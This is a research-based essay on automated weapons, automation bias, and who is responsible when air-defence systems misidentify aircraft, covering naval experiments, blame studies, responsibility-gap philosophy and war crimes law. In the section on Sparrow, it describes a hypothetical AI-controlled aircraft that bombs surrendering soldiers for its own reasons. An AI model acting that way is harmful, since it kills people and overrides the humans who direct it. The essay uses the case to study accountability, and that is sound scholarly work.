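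Modernisation therefore greatly changed the technical part of the error but barely changed the human part. Both crews were expecting an attack, misidentified an approaching aircraft and fired before anyone checked the identification. The judgement on the captain changed more than either part of the error, and the newer standard is better because it gives a captain a reason to seek out information already available aboard his ship.

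Crews can make this mistake without a system like Aegis. In March 2026 a Kuwaiti fighter pilot reportedly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait after taking them for hostile. If the reports are right, the pilot chose the targets and fired three times without an automated air-defence battery selecting them. No inquiry is known to have published its findings, so a wrong label from a ground radar or a data link may have misled him, or a controller may have told him to attack. Until an inquiry establishes what he saw and heard, the shootdowns are poor evidence about any particular cause. But they are a reason to be careful with the other cases, because a misidentification that happens in an automated system might have happened without one.

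## Whether people can overrule a machine in time: the experiments

After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers put naval officers in a simulated combat information centre and tested whether better displays or better training improved their judgement. Other researchers have since looked more narrowly at how often people follow a computer's advice when it is wrong.

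### A display built after the Vincennes

The TADMUS researchers first watched experienced officers work with the Navy's ordinary displays. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that the officers mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and connected past events with the wrong track. Some decided early that a track was a threat and held that view regardless of what they learned later. Investigators had blamed the false report of a descent aboard the Vincennes in 1988 on expectation, and Captain Rogers had blamed a confused track number. Both explanations are more believable if officers made both mistakes in a simulator, without the danger of combat.

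An earlier analysis of how commanders think helps explain these errors. Commanders matched events to a pattern they already knew in 87 percent of the exchanges they used to assess a situation, and worked out a new explanation in only 12 percent. Pattern matching is fast and usually works, but an airliner flying straight towards a ship matches part of the pattern of an attack.

The new display showed information that officers would otherwise have had to remember, but its designers left the decisions to the officers. It plotted a track's altitude and range over time and had an arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, which Crowe had asked the Navy to consider in 1988. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current identification, along with the assumptions an officer had to make to accept it.

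Eight expert teams, each built around a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, tried a slightly earlier version of the display. Each team ran two crowded peacekeeping scenarios with the display and two without it, for a total of 32 runs. With the display, the teams picked out significantly more of the critical aircraft and ships in the early and middle parts of a scenario, but not in the late part. They were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they spent less time telling each other basic sensor data. They gave about as many warnings with the display as without it.

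Morrison and colleagues did not report whether the display prevented mistaken attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, though the officers expected the evidence panel to help with that. The result on defensive action depends on scores that experts gave using a version of a Navy rating scale. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (1999), called it a "major challenge" to get raters using that scale to agree.

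### Teaching officers to doubt a good story

Another part of TADMUS trained officers to question their own conclusions. In one exercise, the instructor says an infallible crystal ball has shown the officer's assessment to be wrong, and the officer has to find another explanation for the same evidence. The instructor then rules out that explanation too, and the officer has to find a third. *Critical Thinking in Tactical Decision Making* (1998) reports two trials of the training.

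| | Surface Warfare Officers School | Naval Postgraduate School |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | 40 trained, 20 untrained | 35, all trained |
| Training | 90 minutes | Two sessions of two hours |
| Items of conflicting evidence noticed at each pause | 1.4 trained, 0.9 untrained | 1.6 before, 2.6 after |
| Agreement with an expert, in the better of two scenarios | 77 percent trained, 43 percent untrained | 60 percent before, 81 percent after |

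The gain in agreement with the expert is large for such a short course, but it appeared in only one of the two scenarios in each trial. At the Postgraduate School, the gain was statistically significant at only one of the three pauses, and without an untrained group for comparison, some of it may have come from practice. The expert was the retired officer who had designed the scenarios, so the officers may partly have been learning to think as he did.

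The training did not make officers less confident. But the simulation stopped while they answered questions, and they could not fire, manoeuvre, interrogate an aircraft or talk to one another. The experiment therefore showed only that officers could find reasons for doubt when asked for them and given time. *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training* (Serfaty, 1996) describes an experiment closer to conditions on a working ship, in which 60 officers in five-person teams were trained to adapt how they coordinated as the pressure rose. Their performance improved, most of all under high stress.

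*Critical Thinking in Tactical Decision Making* describes an air-defence officer whose doubts kept him from firing on a friendly aircraft. The aircraft had apparently come from Iran and did not answer IFF, but it was flying slowly. The officer considered whether an attacking pilot might fly slowly to search by eye or by radar. However, the aircraft was flying in a straight line, which did not fit a visual search, and the ship detected no radar signals. He held his fire and locked a fire-control radar onto the aircraft as a warning. The pilot immediately switched on his transponder and gave a friendly reply.

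### Missile planning with a computer's advice

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, tested the effect of an explicit recommendation. The Navy was developing a Tomahawk cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight, and a strike might involve as many as 128 missiles. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, describes an experiment in which 64 engineering students chose which missile to send to a new target. They worked from a printed table of missiles and targets, once with the computer's three best choices marked and once without. Half of the students received a briefing with intelligence that the computer could not take into account and that made its first choice wrong.

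The students decided significantly faster with the recommendations, but their accuracy did not improve significantly overall. When the recommendation was wrong, they gave significantly more wrong answers and did not slow down, which suggests they seldom stopped to resolve the conflict between the computer's recommendation and the briefing.

This fits automation bias, but the students who received wrong advice also had an extra piece of information to remember and apply, so their task may simply have been harder. Cummings and Guerlain said the result did not establish cause and effect. They still removed the recommendations from their next prototype, which would list the missiles able to reach a target and leave the choice to the operator. That was a sensible precaution, because the advice had saved time without improving the answers.

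In a later study, *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and other colleagues had participants plan missile strikes with an automated aid. Participants used the aid significantly more often when time was short, but their approach to solving the problem did not change significantly. Using a computer more under pressure therefore does not prove that someone has stopped thinking.

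### Nine countries and West Point

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a broader sample than students on one engineering course. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including Britain, China, Russia and the United States. Respondents first tried to identify aircraft on their own, then saw advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers could therefore see when advice changed someone's mind and whether it mattered that the advice came from a machine.

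People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. Over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and the description of the adviser's competence also affected the results.

If the curve holds for military crews, a short introduction to a new system could make sceptics trust it too much, which would fit Hawley's complaint about hurried training on Patriot. But the researchers only compared people who already knew different amounts about AI and who probably differed in other ways too, so the curve does not prove that more teaching would correct over-reliance.

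Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to think that military personnel would do this task differently from the public. Three years later, they and a colleague at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, found that cadets were less prone to automation bias and that their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets, who did the task in May 2025, with 702 members of the original public sample who were similar in age and education.

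Kahn and colleagues think the cadets may have done better because West Point teaches them about AI and about decisions in war, but say they cannot prove it. Another possible reason is that the cadets had two more years to see AI make mistakes than the public, who had answered by June 2023, when chatbots were new to most people. The cadets were also volunteers, 45 percent of those invited, and had not yet served as officers. The result is encouraging about their education, but it does not show how a crew would behave on watch.

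### The opposite mistake

People can also reject good advice from a machine. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer one's own judgement even when there is evidence that the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite Flight 655 as an example, writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this. But Aegis could not recognise an airliner, so the crew had no correct identification to reject, although they did misread or ignore good data.

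A machine's advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can accept or override it, so there are four possible outcomes. In this invented example, the machine gives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. The operator overrides eight of the ten wrong recommendations, but also nine of the 90 right ones.

| Recommendation | Operator follows it | Operator overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Right (90) | 81 correct decisions | 9 new mistakes |
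| Wrong (10) | 2 mistakes | 8 mistakes prevented |

The operator catches most of the machine's errors but still ends up with 11 mistakes, one more than if he had accepted everything. If the machine were right only 60 times in 100, the same operator would cut the mistakes from 40 to 14. At his level of skill, overriding reduces mistakes only if the machine is right less than about 89 percent of the time.

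Counting mistakes equally is too simple for air defence, because firing at an airliner and failing to fire at a missile have different consequences. Still, ordering a crew to override the machine more often does not help unless the crew can tell good advice from bad. To do that, they need information the machine has not already used, such as a flight timetable or a call to the carrier.

### Why operators give way

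Long watches are one reason people fail to overrule a machine in time. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. An operator supervising an automatic weapon has a similar job but may wait months for the one event that matters.

This gets worse when the machine performs well. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People who keep finding the machine's labels correct learn to see checking as a waste of time. Horowitz and Kahn cite another experiment, in which people with little confidence in themselves relied more on an AI. When its advice was poor, they often blamed themselves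 for the bad results and kept relying on it.

Automation can also take away the knowledge an operator needs to disagree with it. Cummings and Guerlain describe a decision as a ladder of steps, from noticing a target through comparing the options to giving the order. A recommendation lets the operator skip most of them and go straight to approval. This saves time, but he may never learn that another missile was nearly as good, or that the recommended one had a failing radio link. If the machine always does the intermediate steps, he loses practice at them. People who have depended on a highly automated aid tend to do worse when they have to take over.

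Automation bias can come from the organisation as well as the operator. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that an interface can mislead even highly trained users such as pilots. It compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to show how an organisation's policies and procedures affect the bias.

Lack of time is harder to fix. In Johnston and colleagues' Persian Gulf scenarios, the rules required crews to wait until an aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it, and by then it might already be close enough to fire at them. Inexperienced officers often handled this badly. According to *Critical Thinking in Tactical Decision Making*, they tended to stop thinking once a possible enemy was within the official range of its weapons. More experienced officers considered the range at which that enemy had fired in the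 past and what it would have to do before launching, which often gave them longer to decide. This may be the most useful skill for overriding a machine, but it cannot help much against a missile seconds away.

Dissent is also risky for the person who speaks up. A sailor who persuades his captain to hold fire and is wrong may die with his shipmates, or face an inquiry if he survives. If he is right, few people ever hear about it. None of these experiments measured that risk. The students and survey respondents had no superior pressing them to agree, and the officers who took the critical-thinking tests worked alone.

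### Stanislav Petrov, 26 September 1983

The best-known case of a person overruling a military warning system is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. He was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of missile engines.

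Most of what is known about Petrov's reasoning comes from his own accounts, which he gave publicly only years later. He said that an American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also said he had not been certain. In his first argument, he asked what else would have to be true if the alarm were real and found the answer implausible, which is the kind of reasoning the TADMUS instructors tried to teach.

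Petrov had several advantages over the crews who shot down aircraft by mistake. A missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, so he had minutes to think, while the Patriot crew that hit the Tornado had one minute and the Iranian operator had less. Petrov could also expect a separate check, because ground radar would soon detect the missiles if they were real. The Patriot crew had only a missing IFF reply, which the computer had already taken into account. Petrov was also an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, but the Gettysburg's watch did not know that its IFF was failing.

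Petrov controlled no weapons. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine. Other people would have had to decide on any response, so it is uncertain whether he prevented a nuclear war, as people often say. Nothing would launch just because he hesitated, which made it easier for him to act on his doubts than it was for Captain Rogers, who believed an aircraft was about to attack his own ship. Even so, Petrov received no reward at the time, and he said his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his logbook up to date.

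### From the laboratory to combat

The experiments probably underestimate some of the difficulties of real combat. Nobody in them was afraid of dying or had been on watch for weeks. Half of Cummings and Guerlain's students received wrong advice, whereas a Patriot operator may see almost no false labels for months. That would give him more reason to trust the machine and less practice at catching its mistakes.

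In other ways the experiments may make people look worse than they are. A student with 90 minutes' training has less experience to draw on than an officer with ten years at sea, and a survey respondent has little reason to try hard. The TADMUS trials most closely resemble conditions on a real ship because naval officers took part and the aircraft were ambiguous. Their findings about memory and fixed first impressions are the safest to apply to combat, since the same errors occurred aboard the Vincennes in 1988. The sizes of the improvements and the curve in Horowitz and Kahn's survey are much less certain.

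There is also little evidence about the AI systems that armed forces now use. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders used an AI system called Maven to get targeting information in minutes, when it once took hours or days. An officer who approves many targets in a day has to choose which few to check again, and an experiment with one aircraft and one piece of advice does not test that choice.

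### Whom observers blame

Many people want a human to control lethal force. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), using a different sample from Horowitz and Kahn's. Support for military AI fell as the machine took over more of the decision, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. These answers concern who should decide, not whom respondents would blame after a mistake.

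Markus Kneer and Markus Christen studied blame more directly in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024). They asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a case adapted from Sparrow, in which an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. Many participants were willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. This suggests that the public may blame a commander less for an attack if the commander delegates it to a machine.

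The closest comparison for a failed override comes from cars. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked participants about crashes in which a person and a machine shared control. When only one made an error, participants mostly blamed that one. When one erred and the other failed to correct it, they blamed the machine less and the human more. An operator who fails to veto a mistaken shot is in much the same position as that driver, and Elish's moral crumple zone would predict the same result.

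The two findings can both be right. Participants may excuse a human who had fully handed over the task but judge one harshly if he was supposed to be watching. If so, putting a supervisor at the console changes who gets the blame even when he has no realistic chance of stopping the weapon. Other research suggests that operators would be blamed less in automatic modes. As Kahn and colleagues note, people generally judge a harmful failure to act less severely than a harmful act, so an operator who failed to press "stop" should be blamed less than one who pressed "fire". An experiment could test this by describing the same mistaken shot in both modes and varying how many seconds the operator had.

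Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, says designers should consider accountability while planning an interface, especially for military use. The experiments on blame give them a practical reason to do so, because a veto button that an operator has only two seconds to press does little to protect an airliner but may ensure that the public blames the operator.

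## Whether there is a responsibility gap

Experiments can show whom people blame for a mistaken shot, but not who deserves the blame. Some philosophers think that nobody deserves the blame for mistaken shots by certain weapons, and that armies should therefore not use those weapons.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not mistaken them for anything else. It has its own reasons for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks whom to try instead, and his argument runs as follows:

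1. In a just war, someone must be able to answer fairly for the people killed.
2. The programmer cannot, because he neither controlled nor predicted what the machine did.
3. The commander cannot, because the machine chose its own target.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish it.
5. Using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

Sparrow defends the first premise on several grounds. He argues that an army treats people like vermin if it kills them without anyone accepting responsibility, that the victims' relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why, and that no court can try a war crime if it cannot identify the criminal. He allows for accidents in which nobody is at fault, so one such accident with a Patriot battery would not rule out the Patriot system. The premise rules out only weapons that typically leave no one responsible.

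He excuses the programmer for two reasons. A manufacturer that warns customers the weapon may attack the wrong target has passed the risk to them. And a machine that learns may act on its experience instead of its original programming, so blaming the programmer would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

The commander is harder to excuse. Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, because he took that risk when he fired. But Sparrow thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its targets, since the commander's orders then influence its actions without determining them. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders do not control but are too young to bear full responsibility. An army could still punish the commander, but in Sparrow's view it would then avoid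 an injustice to the dead only by treating the commander unjustly.

On the fourth premise, Sparrow argues that a punishment must make its target suffer, so that we would feel we had wronged the target if it turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone's life. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges this premise. Oimann cites another philosopher's suggestion that we could restrict what a machine may do or rewrite its code. That would be sensible, but a grieving family would probably see it as a repair rather than a punishment.

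### Fixed rules and machines that learn

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* begins with ordinary machines. An operator who follows the manual takes responsibility for the results, because he knew from the manual what to expect. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is also to blame, unless the fire started because the candle exploded.

Machines that learn while they work upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer did not write the rule the lift was following, and the building's owner could not have known it. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so its makers cannot remove them all beforehand. Matthias attributes every error in a conventional program to the programmer, who wrote each line and could have found and corrected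 the mistake.

By that test, Aegis and Patriot leave no gap. Both followed rules that people had written. Patriot's programmers deliberately chose the broad criteria that led it to label a Tornado as a missile, and the GAO could trace the 1991 clock error in the code. Sparrow himself says that the autonomous weapons of his day, such as cruise missiles, raised no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, reject his conclusion but agree that it does not apply to the semi-autonomous weapons of the time. Sparrow's example also involves a deliberate atrocity, whereas every wrong shot described so far was a mistake or a malfunction. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an essay on the Blog of the APA, argues that near-future machines can only malfunction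 or err, because people give them their goals.

Both philosophers also make a point that applies to older systems. Matthias says that people cannot supervise a machine that works too fast for them or has better information than they do, and his examples include radar-based flight control. Sparrow asks whether we can blame a pilot who fires because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were in much the same position. If they could not check the label, that excuses them but not the people who wrote and approved the criteria.

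*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque only in practice, because their users lack the time or training to understand them, from systems that are opaque in principle, even to their makers. Opacity in principle is common in systems that have learned from very large amounts of data. Patriot was opaque to its crews only in practice. If a weapon is opaque in principle, its users may not know what mistakes it could make, so they cannot restrict its use to avoid them. Matthias's argument is much stronger for such weapons, and Oimann notes that the Kargu-2 drone classifies objects using machine learning.

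### What a commander controls

Himmelreich (2019) disputes Sparrow's third premise, arguing that commanders do have control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. They may not choose the weapon's target, but they can decide whether to deploy it, and usually where and for how long.

The loss of Lieutenant White's F/A-18 in 2003 is a good test of whether there is a responsibility gap. If Hawley is right that a launcher fired by itself, nobody decided to shoot at White. But the commanders can fairly be held responsible for leaving the batteries in automatic mode, because they already knew from the loss of the Tornado that Patriot could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

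Oimann points out, however, that commanders who had control are to blame only if they also knew, or had a duty to know, that the harm might follow. The Army had not told Patriot's operators that its own tests had shown this kind of confusion, so a battery commander may not have known about it before the Tornado was lost. Some would also object that Himmelreich's reply leaves no one responsible for the death itself, because taking a risk is a lesser wrong than killing. But courts hold a drunk driver responsible for the death he causes, although he chose only the risk, and it is hard to see why a commander should be treated differently.

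Champagne and Tonkens accept, for the sake of argument, that nobody may have controlled the machine. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a president or general would agree in advance to take the blame and punishment for whatever the weapons did, along with any praise. The agreement would make that person responsible even without a causal link to the harm, much as a ship's captain accepts responsibility for her officers by taking command. An official who distrusted the weapon would refuse to sign, and if nobody signed, the military should not use it.

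The naval cases suggest that such an agreement might have little effect on the signatory. Captain Rogers held the kind of post Champagne and Tonkens have in mind, and he received a medal. After the Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet, Vice Admiral Wikoff accepted in writing that he had failed to assess the risk, with no known consequence. Someone outside the chain of command must be able to enforce a promise to take the blame.

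The proposal also has a moral problem, because consent can change who is punished without changing who is guilty. A man who volunteers to serve his brother's prison sentence for burglary does not become guilty of the burglary. Champagne and Tonkens anticipate the objection that blame requires a causal link, and reply that nobody has to accept that requirement. That reply is not enough to justify punishment. Their proposal works better if signing also creates a duty to examine the weapon properly, because a general who neglected that duty would deserve blame for her own conduct.

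### Designers, buyers and the chain of command

Miller (2025) thinks there is arguably no moral gap even when a weapon is unpredictable. Leaders who deploy it are responsible for the resulting harm if they knew, or should have known, that it might behave unpredictably. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller appeals to the precautionary principle, which calls for restraint when people know too little about the harm a technology might do.

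This reply fits Patriot well, because people knew about both the clock error and the confusion between aircraft and missiles before anyone died. Sparrow's point about warnings helps divide the blame between buyer and maker. The Army had the test results, so it bears most of the responsibility for sending Patriot to war uncorrected in 2003. The manufacturer bears most of the responsibility for Lohatla if the defence minister was right that it had concealed a dangerous part.

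The "should have known" standard is easy to invoke after an accident but hard to apply. Everyone who buys a large computer system knows that it contains faults, and the makers of a learning weapon might know how often it will err without knowing when. If that general knowledge is enough for blame, anyone who deploys the weapon is culpable from the first day. If it is not enough, nobody may be culpable. Miller's conditions for use make the standard more practical. He would worry less about a weapon that cannot learn during a mission, carries a small warhead and operates where civilians left long ago. An officer who ignored such limits could not plausibly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

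Other philosophers think that plenty of people are responsible and that the problem is how to divide responsibility among them. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks to the military chain of command for a solution. Oimann describes a related view from Sven Nyholm, who compares a military robot to a child gardening with a parent. The child may do most of the work, but the parent started it and is supervising.

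In the Gettysburg case, the captain who fired, the watch officer who did not stop him and whoever accepted the defective software share responsibility, and none of their failings lessens the others. Oimann explains that there is no fixed amount of responsibility to divide, so ten culpable people do not each carry a tenth of the blame.

In practice, though, a long list of contributors gives each of them someone else to blame. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) considers the most pressing danger to be that commanders will use AI as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement. Giving everyone a share of the responsibility would make that easier unless an inquiry names people and states what each did wrong, which the Patriot inquiries did not do.

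Oimann objects on more theoretical grounds that those who believe in the gap mean that no individual user is morally responsible for the particular outcome, and that finding a careless designer does not change this. She is right about what they mean, but a gap in this narrow sense is less alarming. Sparrow's own reasons for wanting someone to answer for a death, such as respect for the dead and an explanation for their families, apply just as well to a designer who hid a fault.

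### Payment without fault, and blameless accidents

In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that a state should be liable for serious violations of the laws of war by its autonomous weapons, even if no individual was at fault. She later extended the idea to lawful attacks that harm civilians, with or without autonomous weapons. She meant state liability to work alongside criminal law.

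Such a rule would have helped the families of Flight 655. Under Crootof's broader proposal, the United States would have owed them the money that it paid without admitting liability, and nobody would have had to prove that the crew was negligent.

However, paying the families does not establish who was to blame. Oimann makes this objection using John Danaher's idea of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a serious harm but can find no suitable target. A wealthy state might also treat the payments as an acceptable price for letting its crews fire early. These are good reasons to keep looking for individuals at fault, but they do not justify delaying the payments.

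Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asks why a gap would be so bad. People already live with accidents for which nobody is responsible. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who loses a remotely controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars. Oimann reports a similar argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller about a bridge that engineers build to withstand agreed conditions. If a once-in-a-century storm destroys it, there may be nobody to blame, but few people would conclude that building bridges is immoral.

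Of the shootings described earlier, the 1989 death aboard the Iwo Jima comes closest to this kind of accident, because the crew had almost no time to stop the gun. But whoever planned the exercise could have considered where a damaged drone might fall and which ships would be behind it.

The comparison with a bridge also flatters weapons, because the people who cross a bridge benefit from it and can usually influence how safe it must be. The passengers of Flight 752 had no say in how often an Iranian missile crew could be wrong. A tolerated rate of error excuses an accident only if someone set it with proper regard for the people at risk. Whoever sets the rate is responsible for that decision, and many apparent responsibility gaps will disappear once an inquiry examines the decision.

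### The moral crumple zone as a rival diagnosis

Elish and the philosophers who write about the responsibility gap both start from the fact that the person at the controls often has little control. Sparrow worries that nobody could fairly be punished, while Elish expects people to find someone to blame anyway. In her account, control has spread across many people and machines, but people still look for one person at the controls.

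One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, and a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent, not whether it had closed. The operators misjudged the state of the reactor and received much of the blame.

The aftermath of Flight 752 fits this pattern well. The commander of the missile vehicle received by far the longest sentence, while no senior officer is known to have been held accountable for placing launchers beside an open airport. The fit is imperfect because, by Iran's own account, the commander broke a rule by firing. He may have deserved a heavy sentence and also been blamed for the failures of others.

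The Vincennes case fits Elish's account badly. The reviewers found human error and praised Aegis, as she would expect, but they then excused the crew. Crowe placed the principal responsibility on Iran, and an institution has less need to blame its own operators when it can blame an outsider.

The Patriot shootings fall between these two. An Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director, but the crew that shot down the Tornado faced no discipline. An investigator should check for the pattern Elish identified, but institutions follow it when it suits them, not after every accident.

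The remedy also depends on which diagnosis is right. Sparrow's argument leads to giving up the weapon, while Elish's leads to examining displays, training and orders before judging the operator. Elish's argument applies equally to weapons that people fire themselves.

### Why war crimes law seldom applies

Miller distinguishes the moral gap from a legal one. Even if someone deserves moral blame for a mistaken shot, he may not have committed a crime under international criminal law.

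The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Its general rule requires intent and knowledge, which means the accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a lower standard in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general tried over the siege of Sarajevo. It held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence could not.

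| State of mind | An officer who shoots down an airliner | War crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | He knows it is an airliner and wants to destroy it | Yes |
| Recklessness | He realises it may well be an airliner and fires regardless | Under some tribunals' case law, but generally not under the Rome Statute |
| Negligence | He believes it is a fighter because he failed to make an easy check | No |
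| Reasonable mistake | He believes it is a fighter after checking carefully | No |

An honest misidentification belongs in one of the last two rows. Under the Rome Statute, a mistake about the facts is a defence if it means that the accused lacked the required intent, even if the mistake was unreasonable. Rogers thought he was firing at an F-14, and the Iranian operator apparently thought he was firing at a cruise missile. A prosecutor would have to prove that the accused had recognised the danger to an airliner and accepted it. War crimes law mainly protects civilians, prisoners, the wounded and enemy forces, so the friendly-fire cases are a matter for national military law.

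Under the Rome Statute's rule of command responsibility, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew, or should have known, about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is close to negligence, so a commander cannot avoid liability by ignoring what his forces do. But the rule applies only if those forces committed a crime, so it does not make him liable for an operator's honest mistake.

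Replacing the operator with a machine does not remove this obstacle. Oimann cites the objection that a weapon cannot act consciously, so it cannot commit the crime on which the commander's liability depends. She adds that commanders train their soldiers, whereas other people largely determine how an autonomous weapon behaves. Automation could also make intent harder to prove, because people make more of the important choices years before an attack, with no particular victim in mind.

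The basic problem long predates autonomous weapons and arises even when people do the aiming themselves. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban-held building and attacked it, killing 42 people. US Central Command found that its forces had broken the rules of engagement and the laws of war, but said the attack was not a war crime because they had not known they were attacking a hospital. It took administrative action against 16 people.

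National law can cover conduct that war crimes law does not. The US Navy charged two of the Stark's officers with dereliction of duty, and the court in Tehran convicted the missile vehicle's commander of firing without permission. Neither charge required proof that the accused had meant to harm civilians.

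## Meaningful human control as a rule for weapons

A rule of meaningful human control would set conditions that a military has to meet before it may use a weapon, whereas courts apply war crimes law after an attack to decide whether someone is guilty.

### A campaign phrase enters diplomacy

The British group Article 36, named after the treaty article that requires states to check whether their new weapons are lawful, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It started from two claims it expected few people to reject. The first was that no machine should apply force without any human control. The second was that someone who presses a fire button because a computer tells him to, without understanding the situation, has no real control. The group used the word "meaningful" to exclude the second case.

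Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, writing for the group in 2016, listed what meaningful human control would require. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users need accurate information about the weapon, the purpose of the attack and the surroundings. People must be able to act and intervene in time, and somebody must be accountable. Most of this work falls to designers, trainers and commanders long before anyone fires.

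Diplomats took up the phrase in 2014, when members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons first met to discuss autonomous weapons. This 1980 treaty has 128 member states and restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. The members decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a new protocol. In 2019 they endorsed 11 non-binding principles, including that accountability cannot pass to a machine. At their 2021 review conference, they could not agree to negotiate new law, although 40 countries had called for it. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible.

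The phrase "meaningful human control" spread partly because it committed nobody to very much. Rebecca Crootof argued in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that its popularity came at the expense of precision. A government that wants to ban autonomous weapons and one that is building them can both endorse it. A vague legal standard can still work. "Reasonable care" is vague too, but courts have made it more specific over many cases. They needed access to evidence to do so, and the American courts dismissed the Flight 655 lawsuits before hearing any.

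### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft, tried to make the idea precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person controls an action if it comes from his own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons. Someone with an irresistible compulsion lacks this control because he would act the same way whatever reasons he had to stop.

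Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person, among its designers or users, who is in a position to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold him responsible for its effects.

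The "system" here can include people and procedures as well as machines. One can test for tracking by changing a fact that ought to matter and asking whether the outcome would change too. Neither condition requires a button or an operator, so a machine that acts too fast for anyone to intervene could meet both if people had chosen its limits well. A weapon can also fail both despite having an operator.

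### What a rule would have needed on the Vincennes

A rule that merely required a human decision would have made no difference on 3 July 1988, because Captain Rogers gave the order and several of his crew had to act before a missile could launch. Tracking gives a better idea of what went wrong. The decision to fire responded to some relevant facts, as when Rogers held back at 20 miles because his ship had detected no fighter radar. But it did not respond to the airliner's climb, since Rogers would have received much the same report if the aircraft had really been descending.

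One lapse does not prove that a system fails to track reasons, because even a careful person sometimes overlooks a good reason. But some of the causes were built in and would have misled the crew on other days as well. The large screens could not show a climb, the IFF range gate did not move with the aircraft, and the crew was under standing orders to label every track from Iran an assumed enemy.

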